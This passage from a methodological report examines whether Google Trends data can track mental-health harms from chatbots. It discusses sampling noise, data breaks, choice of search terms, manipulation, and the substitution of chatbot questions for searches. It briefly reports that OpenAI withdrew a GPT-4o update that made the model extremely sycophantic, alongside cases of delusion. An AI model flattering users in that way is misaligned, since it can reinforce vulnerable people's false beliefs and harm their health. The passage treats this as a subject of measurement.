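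Behnen and colleagues also tested whether pairs of downloads differed significantly. Up to 35% of pairs did, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual cutoff. The worst case was weekly data for "dachdecker", even though its values varied by only 4.6%. The rescaling may explain this, because if one sample puts the peak 5% too high, all the other weeks come out about 5% too low.

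Moon and Barlev downloaded data on six days for the phrase "I'm sad" and for Google's broader topic "Sadness", which groups related searches. They did this for the whole United States and for each state, and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the downloads match and near 0 when they have almost nothing in common. Series with no zeros averaged 0.95. Those with up to 10% zeros averaged 0.73, and those with more than half zeros averaged 0.06, which makes them useless. (Because "I'm sad" contains an apostrophe, Google's filter may have caused some of those zeros.)

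Noise of this size can change a study's conclusions. In *Evaluating single-sample Google Trends research studies*, Raubenheimer, Buckley and colleagues (2023) reproduced the results of four published studies from the original data, then repeated each analysis on 130 newly downloaded samples. Results varied for all four studies, with differences ranging from minor to significant. The abstract does not identify which conclusions held up. One of the four was a 2014 paper by Lazer and colleagues on Google Flu Trends. Sampling noise does not affect its finding that Flu Trends overestimated flu, because that comparison used Flu Trends' published estimates and the CDC's figures, not Google Trends samples.

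### Rare terms and the dispute over the tool

Rare terms are noisier because fewer searches for them end up in the sample, and small counts vary more in proportion to their size. Suppose Google samples 10% of searches. A term with 100,000 searches a week would appear 10,000 times in the sample, with a random error of about 1%. A term with 1,000 searches would appear 100 times, with an error of 10%. In a region with a twentieth of the country's population, the rarer term would appear about five times, with an error of 45%, and Google might well show a 0.

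In *Using Google Trends Data for Global Research*, York collected dozens of samples for each of 6,800 queries and found the same pattern. Results were noisier for smaller populations, for places where fewer people used the internet and for earlier years.

Researchers disagree about whether these problems make Google Trends unusable. Franzén (2023), in *Big data, big problems*, downloaded the same query on different days, got very different results, and advised scientists in all fields to stop using the tool. Raubenheimer (2024), in *Of babies, bathwater, and big data*, replied that her query, the name "Jakob Scharf" in Denmark, combined a rare term with a small country. He took many samples of the same query and combined them into a stable series. Moon and Barlev also think her query was too rare to judge the tool by. They defend using Google Trends for common searches if researchers treat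 it sceptically and look for other evidence, but consider it poorly suited to detecting small effects.

Franzén's advice is too broad, since data on one rare name can't show that data on common searches are unreliable. But someone monitoring chatbot harm would often have the same problem she did, because the searches most specific to the harm are likely to be rare. Moon and Barlev's conditions would exclude many of the series such a person would most like to use. National weekly data on common terms such as "depression" would probably pass, but the effect of chatbots on them is likely to be small and might not be visible.

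Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that used Google Trends and found that the large majority did not consider whether their data were reliable across samples.

### A procedure for downloading

These steps combine advice from Raubenheimer and from Moon and Barlev, with some additions for a monitor that has to run for years.

1. Write down the exact request, including the term, place, category, dates and whether the values are daily or weekly.
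2. Send the same request on several different days. Moon and Barlev say that all requests made on one day use the same sample.
3. Check for zeros. If there are any, try a broader term, a larger region or longer intervals.
4. Put the downloads on the same scale, for example by dividing each one by its own mean, and average them week by week.
5. Report how much the downloads differed as well as the average.
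6. Save every file unchanged, with the date of the download.

Averaging works because errors in independent samples partly cancel out. If the standard deviation between downloads is s, the sum of k independent errors has a variance of k × s². Dividing the sum by k gives the average a variance of s²/k, so:

noise in the average = s / √k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a term's true value is 40 in one week and 44 in the next, and that s is 6.

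| Downloads averaged | Noise in one week's value | Noise in the difference between two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The last column is larger by a factor of √2 because both weeks contain noise. With one download, the rise of 4 points is less than half the noise. The rise reaches twice the noise, a common standard for taking a change seriously, with about 18 downloads.

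Those 18 downloads would take 18 days, a serious drawback for a monitor meant to estimate current conditions. The newest week will always have the fewest downloads and the most noise. The monitor could publish a provisional figure after a day or two and revise it as more samples come in, but it should require a larger rise before raising an alarm about the latest week.

To handle zeros, Moon and Barlev suggest averaging only the values above zero, or taking the median. The median is safer. Suppose nine downloads would have given 8, 9, 10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, but Google replaced the three lowest with 0. The average of the original nine is 12.1, while the average of the remaining six is 13.7, because Google removed only low values. The median of all nine is 12 with or without the replacement. The median works only if fewer than half the values are zeros.

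Averaging cannot remove an error that all the downloads share. If each download has a random error of typical size s and a shared error of size b, the average of k downloads has a typical total error of √(s²/k + b²). With s at 6 and b at 5, the error is 7.8 for a single download and still 5.0 for 100. Shared errors would come from queries that Google always filters out, searches it assigns to the wrong region, and searches by people curious about a lawsuit. Some of the privacy noise might also be shared, if Google adds the same noise to every download.

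A monitor that runs for more than five years also has to join separate windows of weekly data. Moon and Barlev did this with searches about depression in Egypt from 2011 to 2023. They downloaded three five-year windows, each sharing one year with the next. For each week in the year shared by the first two windows, they divided the value in the second window by the value in the first. They averaged these ratios, giving more weight to weeks with high values because rounding affects those least. The average was about 0.56, and they multiplied the whole first window by it. Any error in that number changes every earlier week by the same percentage, and each further join adds another error, so it is worth averaging several downloads of each window first.

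Old downloads are worth keeping because Google's figures for the past can change. On 6 November 2023, Moon and Barlev noticed that nearly every term they looked up had jumped or plunged worldwide on 30 October. When they repeated the requests on later days, the anomalies had gone. With an archive, an agency could check whether such an anomaly had caused a false alarm, and outsiders could test the monitor on the figures it had at the time. Google also keeps its lists of suddenly popular searches for only seven days, so Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) saved more than a year of them from 125 countries in *GoogleTrendArchive*. An agency that used Google Health Trends could keep an archive but not publish it.

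### The break on 1 January 2022

Google has changed how it collects or assigns searches several times. It marks changes on its charts at the start of 2011, 2016, 2017 and 2022 but gives few details, and other breaks are not marked. For example, searches under Google's topic for psychological stress fell worldwide around the end of 2016 and recovered two years later. Searches for "stress" or "stressed" did not fall in the same way, which suggests that Google had changed what the topic covered.

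The 2022 change matters most for chatbots. In July of that year, Google told users of Google Health Trends that it would draw on a more comprehensive sample, and applied the change to all data from 1 January 2022. *Infodemiologists Beware* (2022) compared weekly data on 421 search topics in 30 countries, downloaded that June for another project, with data for the same weeks downloaded after the change. The median correlation between the two versions was about 0.96 for 2019, 2020 and 2021, but only 0.26 for the first months of 2022, where the new values were generally higher.

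The comparison for 2022 covers only 21 weeks, and a short series without a full seasonal cycle tends to have a lower correlation, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The study tested only Google Health Trends, but the Google Trends website marks an improvement to its data collection on the same date, so it is safest to assume that both changed. The author warns researchers not to treat an increase after 1 January 2022 as a real increase in searches.

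Moon and Barlev suggest correcting for such breaks by adjusting the data or by adding a variable to the model that marks whether each value comes before or after the break. That would work if Google had raised all the values by the same proportion. The low correlation suggests that the pattern of rises and falls also changed, which a single correction cannot fix.

That leaves only 11 months of consistent data before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. This is too short to show what a normal year looks like, and the 988 crisis line launched in the middle of it. A monitor's builders could extend the comparison period to GPT-4o's release in May 2024, since most of Vanderbilt's cases came later. That would give them more than two years of data, but any harm from earlier chatbots would count as normal.

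Google's new interface will soon lose even those 11 months. On 6 December 2026, its 1,800-day window reaches back to 1 January 2022. After that, it loses a day of pre-ChatGPT data every day, and by early November 2027 none will be left. The website still has data back to 2004, but from 2027 a single request for weekly values will no longer reach the start of 2022.

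## Choosing the search terms

A search term is useful for monitoring if a large share of the searches for it come from affected people, and if it is searched often enough for Google to give stable figures. Few terms for chatbot harm are likely to meet both conditions.

### Names, descriptions and general distress

Most people who search for "AI psychosis" or "ChatGPT psychosis" have probably seen the name in the news and want to know what it means. Searches for these names would rise after a documentary or a lawsuit, and fall once most people knew the names, even if the number of people harmed stayed the same.

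Other searches describe a problem with a chatbot in ordinary words, such as "husband thinks ChatGPT is alive" or "addicted to ChatGPT". These most likely come from relatives and from users who have begun to worry about themselves. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that harmful chatbot use at Vanderbilt was most common among patients in their first episode of psychosis. Many of their families would not yet have known any psychiatric terms. But "how to stop talking to AI" could come from someone who is dependent on a chatbot or from a customer trying to reach a human at an airline. News stories may also lead people to blame a chatbot for problems they would once have described differently.

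General distress terms, such as "depression" or "panic attack", don't mention chatbots, and almost anyone might search for them. Search volumes vary with the season, exams, job losses and celebrity deaths, and can also change for reasons unrelated to mood. In Britain, searches under Google's "Boredom" topic had closely matched surveys of how bored people felt. Moon and Barlev found that these searches jumped by more than 10 standard deviations on 5 June 2023 because the answer to that day's Wordle puzzle was "ennui". An earlier jump, in March 2020, reflected a real increase in boredom, which also appeared in surveys. The related searches that Google listed for that jump included "bored during lockdown".

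### What a doubling of cases would look like

Suppose a general distress term gets 1,000,000 searches a month, and 10,000 people harmed by chatbots each search for it twice. They make 20,000 of the searches, or 2%. If the number of people harmed doubled and everyone else searched as before, the total would rise by 2%, to 1,020,000.

If 5 million people read a news story and 2% of them search for the term, that adds 100,000 searches, or 10%. The number of people harmed would have to rise sixfold, to 60,000, to add as many.

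The table extends the example to the other kinds of search term. All the figures are invented except the 150,000 searches for a name, which is a marketing agency's estimate of searches for "AI psychosis" in 2025.

| Kind of term | Searches a month | Searches by affected people | Rise if cases double | Searches added by a big story | Rise after the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General distress | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 100,000 | 10% |
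| Name | 150,000 | 3,000 | 2% | 100,000 | 67% |
| Description | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 200 | 10% |

Descriptions do best in this example because affected people make half the searches. But 2,000 searches a month is only about 460 a week. If Google samples a tenth of them, the weekly figure is based on 46 searches and has a random error of about 15%, assuming Google shows a figure at all. Researchers can reduce this error by combining many phrasings into a single request, which Google Trends allows with a plus sign. Twenty phrasings as common as this one would bring the total to 40,000 searches a month.

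### Searches and news in 2025 and 2026

There are few published figures on searches for "AI psychosis". The marketing agency Fractl reported 150,000 searches in one month of 2025, up 2,285% in a quarter, which implies about 6,300 a month before the rise. News coverage grew quickly, but cases almost certainly did not increase 24-fold in three months. Vanderbilt found only about one case a month after May 2024.

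In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Østergaard had suggested in a 2023 article that chatbots might trigger delusions, and between May and June 2025 the article's monthly views rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) notes that news coverage spiked at the same time. In August, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at UCSF, posted on social media that he had seen a dozen people hospitalised after losing touch with reality because of AI, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI Psychosis*. In September, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, still described the name "AI psychosis" as having "emerged recently". The update may also have harmed more people, but searches for a name that was just coming into use could not show that.

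Users' descriptions of their experiences changed much earlier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about becoming emotionally attached to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers designed a method for monitoring such posts as they appear. When they ran it on the old posts, it detected the increase by October 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's behaviour became a public issue. They chose the method knowing what had happened, and many of the posts may have come from people whom ChatGPT had helped. Even so, the result is a good reason to prefer search terms based on users' descriptions to those based on names.

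News coverage is also a poor guide to how many people are being harmed. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, examined 71 articles about only 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. (The abstract calls these 61 cases, but the review found only 36, so they must be articles.) Of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded anything about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit filed this month may concern a death last year, so coverage can rise long after the harm.

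All 71 articles appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, but Dolan describes earlier stories in the *New York Times* and *Rolling Stone*. Chung and colleagues screened only the first 100 Google News results for each query, which probably favoured recent articles. The articles' dates therefore can't be used to track how coverage grew.

In spring 2026, "AI psychosis" gained a second meaning. In March, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported Andrej Karpathy's remark that he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December as he tried to find out what coding agents could do. *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (Axios, 2026) described other developers who were losing sleep over the same tools. Some searches for "AI psychosis symptoms" may now come from overworked programmers.

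EarlyTerms' *AI Psychosis* (2026), a page on an automated trend-tracking site, estimated that searches peaked at about 4,200 a month in May and June 2026. That is 97% below Fractl's figure, but the comparison is unreliable because the two sources may count differently, and EarlyTerms dates the term's emergence to March 2026, long after psychiatrists and journalists had begun using it. The page's list of related searches is more informative. People added "meaning", "news", "article", "reddit", "cases" and "symptoms", and most of these words suggest that they were reading about the subject.

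### Asking experts, computers or patients

The quickest way to choose terms is to ask experts, who can also explain why each one belongs. But experts may not know what people in distress type. Bojanić and colleagues criticise earlier suicide research for relying on experts in this way, and for testing dozens or hundreds of terms without a good reason for each.

The researchers instead asked people who had recently used British mental health services, and had looked for suicide-related content online, to write down their searches. Of 533 people, 196 did so, giving 520 usable entries. The researchers began with searches that at least two people had reported, combined synonyms and abbreviations, and checked what else each term brought up. For example, people worried about what their dogs had eaten were searching for "toxicity", so the researchers changed the term to "toxicity -dog", which excludes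 searches containing "dog". They ended up with 36 terms.

Only one of the 36 terms concerned a symptom or diagnosis, whereas many experts would have started with "depression". But the survey asked only about suicide-related searches, so people may have left out searches about their symptoms. The participants also differed from the people whose deaths the study tried to track. About two thirds were women, and about two thirds were aged 18 to 34. Although the terms came from patients, their correlations with suicide were modest and unstable.

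The same method could work for chatbots. The Human Line Project could ask its members and their relatives what they searched for before they understood what was happening. Their memories may be unreliable, because someone who has since learned the term "AI psychosis" may believe they searched for it at the time. It would be better to ask them to share their search histories, as the 43 hospital patients did in the study Loch and Kotov describe.

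Automatic selection, the method behind Flu Trends, can find phrases that neither experts nor patients would mention. But among 50 million queries, some will match the data by chance, and for chatbots these chance matches would be especially close.

### Why rising series match

Chatbot use has risen almost continuously. Dolan gives an estimate of 100 million monthly ChatGPT users in January 2023, and *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* puts the figure at 700 million in July 2025. If harm rose too, it would correlate with any search that was becoming more popular.

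The table shows how this happens, with invented figures for chatbot users and for an unrelated search.

| Week | Chatbot users (millions) | Change | Searches for "pickleball courts" (thousands) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | – | 20 | – |
| 2 | 54 | +4 | 21 | +1 |
| 3 | 55 | +1 | 23 | +2 |
| 4 | 58 | +3 | 26 | +3 |
| 5 | 60 | +2 | 26 | 0 |
| 6 | 65 | +5 | 29 | +3 |
| 7 | 65 | 0 | 31 | +2 |
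| 8 | 67 | +2 | 35 | +4 |
| 9 | 70 | +3 | 36 | +1 |

The correlation between chatbot users and searches for pickleball courts is 0.97 because both rose over time. The correlation between their weekly changes is only 0.07, so searches for pickleball courts did not tend to rise more in weeks when chatbots gained many users.

Automatic selection could even prefer the irrelevant search to a relevant one. If each series consists of a straight upward trend plus other variation, then:

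correlation = √(f1 × f2) + ρ × √((1 − f1) × (1 − f2))

Here f1 and f2 are the shares of each series' variance that come from its trend, and ρ is the correlation between what remains of the two series once their trends are removed. Suppose the trend accounts for 90% of the variance in harm and 95% of the variance in pickleball searches, and that ρ is zero. The correlation between harm and pickleball searches is then 0.92. A search that responds to harm, with a ρ of 0.5, but whose trend accounts for only 60% of its variance, has a correlation with harm of 0.83. Ranking searches by correlation would therefore put pickleball first.

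Another problem is that searches about AI tend to rise and fall together. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) analysed monthly US searches for 20 AI-related terms and found that a single shared factor accounted for 58.8% of their variation. Searches for a term that mentions a chatbot are therefore likely to reflect general interest in AI as well as any harm.

Comparing weekly changes removes a shared straight-line trend, but the changes are noisier than the original values. If delusions take months to form, much of the real signal may be in the trend, and an analyst who used only weekly changes could miss a slow increase in harm. Using changes also doesn't help when one event affects both series in the same week, as a major news story might.

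### Safeguards

The builders should fix the list of search terms before comparing any of them with the reference data, and register it publicly or with a third party. Otherwise they could try 200 terms and report only the five that worked. The registration should include the exact phrasings, combinations, exclusions and time lags. Even then, the builders may have chosen terms because of data they had already seen, such as the 2025 spike in searches for "AI psychosis", so only data collected after registration can test the list fairly.

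The list should also include comparison terms that chatbot harm is unlikely to affect, some about AI, such as "AI safety", and others about ordinary health problems. If "addicted to ChatGPT" and "AI safety" both double in the same week, the most likely cause is interest in AI or a fault in the data. The forum post *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* points out that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high until 1 August and returned to their earlier trend the next day. One reader suggested that a European Union consultation that opened on 6 June was the cause, but doubted that it explained the end date. The abrupt start and end look more like a change in Google's data, or automated searching, than public interest. The jump also overlapped with the first wave of news about chatbots and delusions. During that period, a monitor without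 comparison terms could easily have mistaken a similar jump for harm.

The model also needs a measure of news volume. In *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic*, Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues (2026) used Media Cloud, a free archive of online news, to calculate the daily share of articles that mentioned each of three drugs. They then compared this share with Google searches in each US state. One unit of coverage, roughly the level on a heavy news day, was associated with 21.3% more same-day searches for hydroxychloroquine, 18.3% more for ivermectin and 12.8% more for remdesivir. Searches had a much weaker association with later coverage. Interest in ivermectin stayed about as high for the next two days, so a model should also include coverage from previous days.

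Correcting for news can also remove real harm from the estimate, a risk shared by the 2013 revision of Flu Trends. If a dangerous new chatbot injured many people and reporters noticed at once, the correction would remove much of the rise in searches as an effect of the news. The delay between an injury and a lawsuit reduces this risk, since much of the coverage concerns old cases. Media Cloud would also miss some publicity, such as Sakata's announcement of his dozen patients on social media and Karpathy's remark on a podcast.

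Finally, someone has to review the list as the vocabulary changes. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) finds "AI psychosis", "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI-induced psychosis" all in use, and objects that "AI psychosis" groups together conditions that psychiatrists usually keep separate. James MacCabe of King's College London prefers "AI delusional disorder". Chung and colleagues adjusted their search words as journalists' terms changed. That is reasonable in a review of news stories, but a monitor that freely added popular new terms could create an artificial trend. It would be safer to review the list twice a year and track each new term alongside the old list for several months before counting it toward the results. Forum posts like those Dai and colleagues studied would be a good source of new terms.

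Old terms can also become less useful as people get used to a subject. Dai and colleagues found that among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, although many more people were using it. Searches for "AI psychosis" could similarly fall as people learn what the term means.

### Whether to publish the list

Outsiders could not rebuild the first Flu Trends model because Google kept its 45 queries secret. A health agency using Google Trends would have less reason to keep its search terms secret, since anyone could look up the same terms. If it published them, other researchers could repeat the analysis and notice when a term's meaning had changed.

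Bojanić and colleagues had a better reason to withhold their exact terms. They wanted to avoid spreading searches that could help someone harm themselves, so they published descriptions instead, such as "generic suicidal ideation". But they say that small differences in wording can change the results, and that studies in the United States and Spain found no link for phrases similar to some of theirs. Without the exact wording, other researchers can't tell whether the results differ because of the country or the phrasing. Most terms about chatbots pose no such danger, so an agency could publish those and share the few dangerous ones only with qualified researchers.

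Manipulation is a more general problem. Google's filter for repeated searches makes it hard for one person to change the figures. But if a viral post persuaded 1,000 people to search once for a description that normally gets 2,000 searches a month, the total would rise by 50%, the same as if cases had doubled in the earlier example. Campaigners might do this to raise the estimate. A chatbot company that wanted to lower it couldn't reduce other people's searches, but it could get people to search for the comparison terms, which would make a real increase look like general interest in AI. Some people would also look up the terms out of curiosity, as readers of the *New York Times* did in 2008.

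The descriptions most useful to a monitor are therefore also the easiest to manipulate. An agency could publish its names and general distress terms immediately, deposit the descriptions with an independent registry, and release them a year later, when it replaces them with new ones. The public would have to trust the agency for that year, although outside researchers could inspect the list under an agreement. The agency could also publish some of the descriptions and keep others with similar meanings private. A jump in searches for only the published ones would suggest manipulation or curiosity.

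## When people ask a chatbot instead of searching

People who start using a chatbot often change where they look for information. Someone who used to type "why can't I sleep" into Google may now ask ChatGPT. This substitution means that chatbot use, the exposure being studied, also changes the search data used to study it. Searches that would reveal a harm could therefore disappear while the harm grows. Flu Trends did not have this problem, because catching flu does not change where people look for information. Google's earlier changes to health searches did distort Flu Trends, but they were unrelated to who had flu.

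### Searching before and after adoption

The most useful measurement comes from Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*. They used 2022 and 2023 data from Comscore, which records the desktop browsing of a large panel of Americans. They identified 2,041 adopters, defined as people who had visited a chatbot in three consecutive weeks. Because people who take up chatbots may differ from people who never do, they compared adopters only with people who adopted later. They also adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites to account for changes in overall computer use.

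Before adoption, these people made an average of 32.7 searches a week. That number rose by about 18 in the first three weeks, probably because the definition of adoption picks out weeks when people are busy on their computers. There was no detectable change for the next four months. From the 20th week after adoption, people made 7.1 fewer searches a week than expected, a fall of 21.7%. Padilla and colleagues think people needed that long to learn what a chatbot could do.

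The table shows the fall for each kind of search. The last column is a 95% range calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Kind of search | Searches a week before | Change after 20 weeks | Percentage change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All search engines | 32.7 | −7.1 | −22% | −43% to −1% |
| Google only | 17.7 | −5.6 | −31% | −67% to +4% |
| Containing a question word | 3.8 | −1.3 | −33% | −58% to −9% |
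| One or two words | 5.0 | −1.5 | −29% | −55% to −3% |
| Long searches | 6.6 | −2.5 | −37% | −61% to −14% |
| Only the name of a website | 0.8 | −0.2 | −30% | −69% to +9% |

The ranges are wide, so 21.7% is only a rough guide. The Google row matters most to a monitor built on Google Trends, and its range includes no change. People who adopted around April 2023, when Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to everyone, made 18.8 fewer searches a week in total but no fewer on Google, so they must have cut back on Bing or other search engines. People who had adopted a few weeks earlier showed no overall fall. The gap between these two groups is about twice its standard error, although Padilla and colleagues say that the adopter groups do not differ meaningfully.

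They also say that searches for a website's name did not decline, but the estimated fall is 30%, about the same as for the other kinds of search. These searches were too rare to measure the change well.

Among adopters, long searches fell the most, by 37%, while all searches fell by 22%, so the share of searches that were long fell by about a fifth. The paper gives both six and seven words as the minimum length of a long search. Descriptions such as "how to stop talking to AI" are often long, so the searches most specific to chatbot harm may be among the first that people take to a chatbot instead.

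The effect on national figures in 2023 was probably small. Adopters were under 3% of the regular users in the panel, but they searched about four times as much as the average user, so they made roughly 11% of all searches. A 21.7% fall in their searches would have lowered the total by about 2.4%. About half of Americans now use chatbots every week, so the effect could be much larger today.

In the 185 reports of delusions and other harms described earlier, the median person had used a chatbot for 12 months, which is longer than the five-month delay before searching fell in the panel. If those people were like the panel, most had used a chatbot long enough for their searching to fall.

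*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar data but concludes that chatbots can complement search. In Comscore records from 2019 to 2024, the study found a brief rise in searching around the time of adoption and a lasting increase in the number of websites people visited. It also recorded the browsing of 308 people in 2025. Only about 8% of chatbot users' browsing sessions included a visit to a chatbot, and most sessions still involved a search engine.

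The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both found a brief rise around adoption, which may come from the way researchers identify adopters. People can also use both tools in the same session and still search less than they would have. When people switched between the two during a session and did not go back, 60% of the switches were from search to a chatbot and 40% were the reverse. People building a monitor should expect some substitution but can't assume it is as large as 21.7% or the same for every topic.

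### AI answers inside Google

People can also get an AI answer without leaving Google. AI Overviews are summaries that usually appear at the top of the results page. AI Mode is a separate version of the search engine that works like a chatbot and accepts follow-up questions.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested AI Overviews and AI Mode in a randomised experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid AI Overviews from one group, sent another group's searches to AI Mode and left a third group's searches unchanged.

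Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. When people saw one, they clicked on 0.38 outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. But the overviews had no detectable effect on how often people searched. People who saw them averaged 98 searches in two weeks, five more than those who didn't. This is reassuring for monitoring, which relies on counts of searches rather than clicks. However, the standard error was 8.6 searches, so hiding the overviews could have reduced searching by as much as 22% or increased it by as much as 12%.

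The AI Mode results are harder to interpret because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and Agarwal and Sen treat them as exploratory. They recorded 12,507 searches from the 295 people assigned to AI Mode, about 42 each, compared with about 91 each in the other two groups. The gap is partly because people dropped out and partly because the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, however many follow-up questions it contained.

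Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* reports on another experiment that sent people's searches to AI Mode. Participants' search sessions fell by 23%, or 0.92 a day from 4.0, but again one session may have contained several questions.

AI answers may also change how people word their searches. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, searches of six to nine words are growing fastest, perhaps because people now write to Google as they would to a chatbot. A longer search is more likely to contain a common word such as "depression" and less likely to match a fixed phrase. Figures for common words could therefore rise while figures for fixed phrases fall, even if the number of people searching stayed the same.

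### Whether people are searching less

Figures on the total amount of searching seem to contradict each other. Datos, which tracks browsing, found that Google searches per user on American desktop computers fell by nearly 20% in the year to late 2025, according to PPC Land. Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025* cites Datos's October figure of 103 searches per user, down 15% from 121 a year earlier. PPC Land later reported that the number dropped to 95.3 in December and was back at 102.5 in March 2026. Searching usually dips at the end of the year, so the recovery may be mostly seasonal.

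Google, on the other hand, said in *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* (May 2026) that queries were at an all-time high, mainly because of its new AI features. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, reported strong numbers again for the third quarter.

Both can be true because Datos measured searches per person on desktops in one country, while Google was describing its whole business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people made 10 billion searches on desktops and 20 billion on phones last year. This year desktop searches fall 20% to 8 billion, phone searches rise 10% to 22 billion, and people type 3 billion questions into AI Mode. The total rises 10% to 33 billion, even though each desktop user searches much less.

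The total number of searches can also rise while searches on particular subjects move elsewhere. Similarweb, another tracking company, found that 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google, and Search Engine Journal notes that this figure was the same in September 2025 and May 2026. But Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* points out that someone can remain a Google user while taking more and more questions of a certain type to ChatGPT. Search data would be much less reliable for monitoring mental health if people still used Google for shopping and the weather but asked a chatbot about panic attacks.

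### Whether Google Trends counts AI Mode

AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026 (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). How Google Trends treats those searches therefore affects every query share, though only slightly so far.

Google's public statements do not fully settle whether the public Google Trends figures include the questions people type into AI Mode. AI Mode answers a question by running several searches of its own. Google says that Trends filters out those searches, but does not say whether it also filters out the typed questions. The AI Mode report uses what it calls Trends data, but according to a note on its last page, Trends data from AI Mode is not available on the public website. The public figures most likely leave out AI Mode questions, including follow-ups, though Google may count them in the totals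 without publishing them separately.

If Google leaves AI Mode questions out of its search data, they are missing just as questions to ChatGPT are. If Google includes them, the query share for "depression" could fall as conversations get longer. Someone might ask AI Mode about depression and then type four follow-ups such as "does that apply to teenagers?" The conversation would add five searches to the total but only one to the count for "depression". Goodwin reports that prompts per session more than doubled between January and October.

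Google Search Console, a tool for website owners, counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions*. Google Trends is a different product and may not do the same.

A monitor's builders could look for signs of whether Google's search data includes AI Mode by tracking searches for the names of big websites, which people have little reason to type into AI Mode. If the data excludes AI Mode, these names' share of all queries should rise as other searches move there. If the data includes it, the growing number of follow-up questions should lower their share. The builders would need to average across many names, since any one website can gain or lose popularity.

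### How substitution biases the query share

Substitution does not always distort the query share, because it reduces both the searches for a term and the total. What matters is which falls faster:

new share ÷ old share = (1 + g) × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − a)

In the table, g is the growth in the number of people in distress, d is the fall in distress-related searches per distressed person, and a is the fall in all searches. The table uses the 21.7% fall that Padilla and colleagues found, and one row uses their 31.5% estimate for Google alone. The values of d in the last three rows are invented.

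| Case | d | a | Change in share if distress stays the same | Change in distress that would keep the share level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics move equally | 21.7% | 21.7% | None | None |
| Distress moves faster | 40% | 21.7% | −23% | +31% |
| Distress moves faster, Google estimate | 40% | 31.5% | −12% | +14% |
| Distress moves more slowly | 10% | 21.7% | +15% | −13% |

In the second row, the share falls to 0.6 ÷ 0.783, or 77% of its old value. If distress also rose by about 31%, the share would stay the same, and a monitor that ignored substitution would show no change.

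The last row shows the opposite bias. People in distress might keep using Google to find a crisis line's number or a nearby therapist, while asking a chatbot about recipes and homework. Searches about distress would then make up a larger share of a smaller total. The monitor would show a 15% rise in distress, and its operators might blame chatbots even though distress had not risen.

These calculations assume that everyone reduces their searching by the same proportion, that AI Mode is missing from Google Trends, and that a distressed person would otherwise search as often as before. The first assumption exaggerates the bias. If chatbot users make only half of all searches and half of searches about distress, the 23% fall in the second row shrinks to about 10%.

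The share of searches that are about distress can also change when chatbot users reduce their searches on every topic by the same percentage. Suppose they make 60% of the searches about distress but only 40% of all searches, perhaps because they are younger. If each of them then searches 21.7% less on every topic, the share falls by about 5%.

The worst case for a monitor is when chatbots do cause harm. Suppose that using a chatbot makes a person 20% more likely to be in distress, and that chatbot users search 40% less about distress and 21.7% less overall. The next table shows what happens as the proportion of people using chatbots rises from 20% to 50%. Each figure is indexed to 100 for a population with no chatbot users.

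| | 20% use chatbots | 50% use chatbots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in distress | 104.0 | 110.0 | +6% |
| Searches about distress | 94.4 | 86.0 | −9% |
| All searches | 95.7 | 89.2 | −7% |
| Query share | 98.7 | 96.5 | −2% |

When people ask a chatbot instead of searching, the query share can fall even as more people are in distress. A region where chatbots spread quickly would then look healthier in the search data than one where they spread slowly, even though chatbots had harmed more of its people.

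### Whether mental-health questions move faster

The direction of the bias depends on whether people are moving mental-health questions to chatbots faster than other questions. Nobody seems to have measured this. Padilla and colleagues had data on what people typed into search engines but not on what they asked chatbots, and did not report health searches separately. Google lists health and wellness among the ten most popular topics in AI Mode, but when describing that category it mentions exercise, medical information and diet, not mental health.

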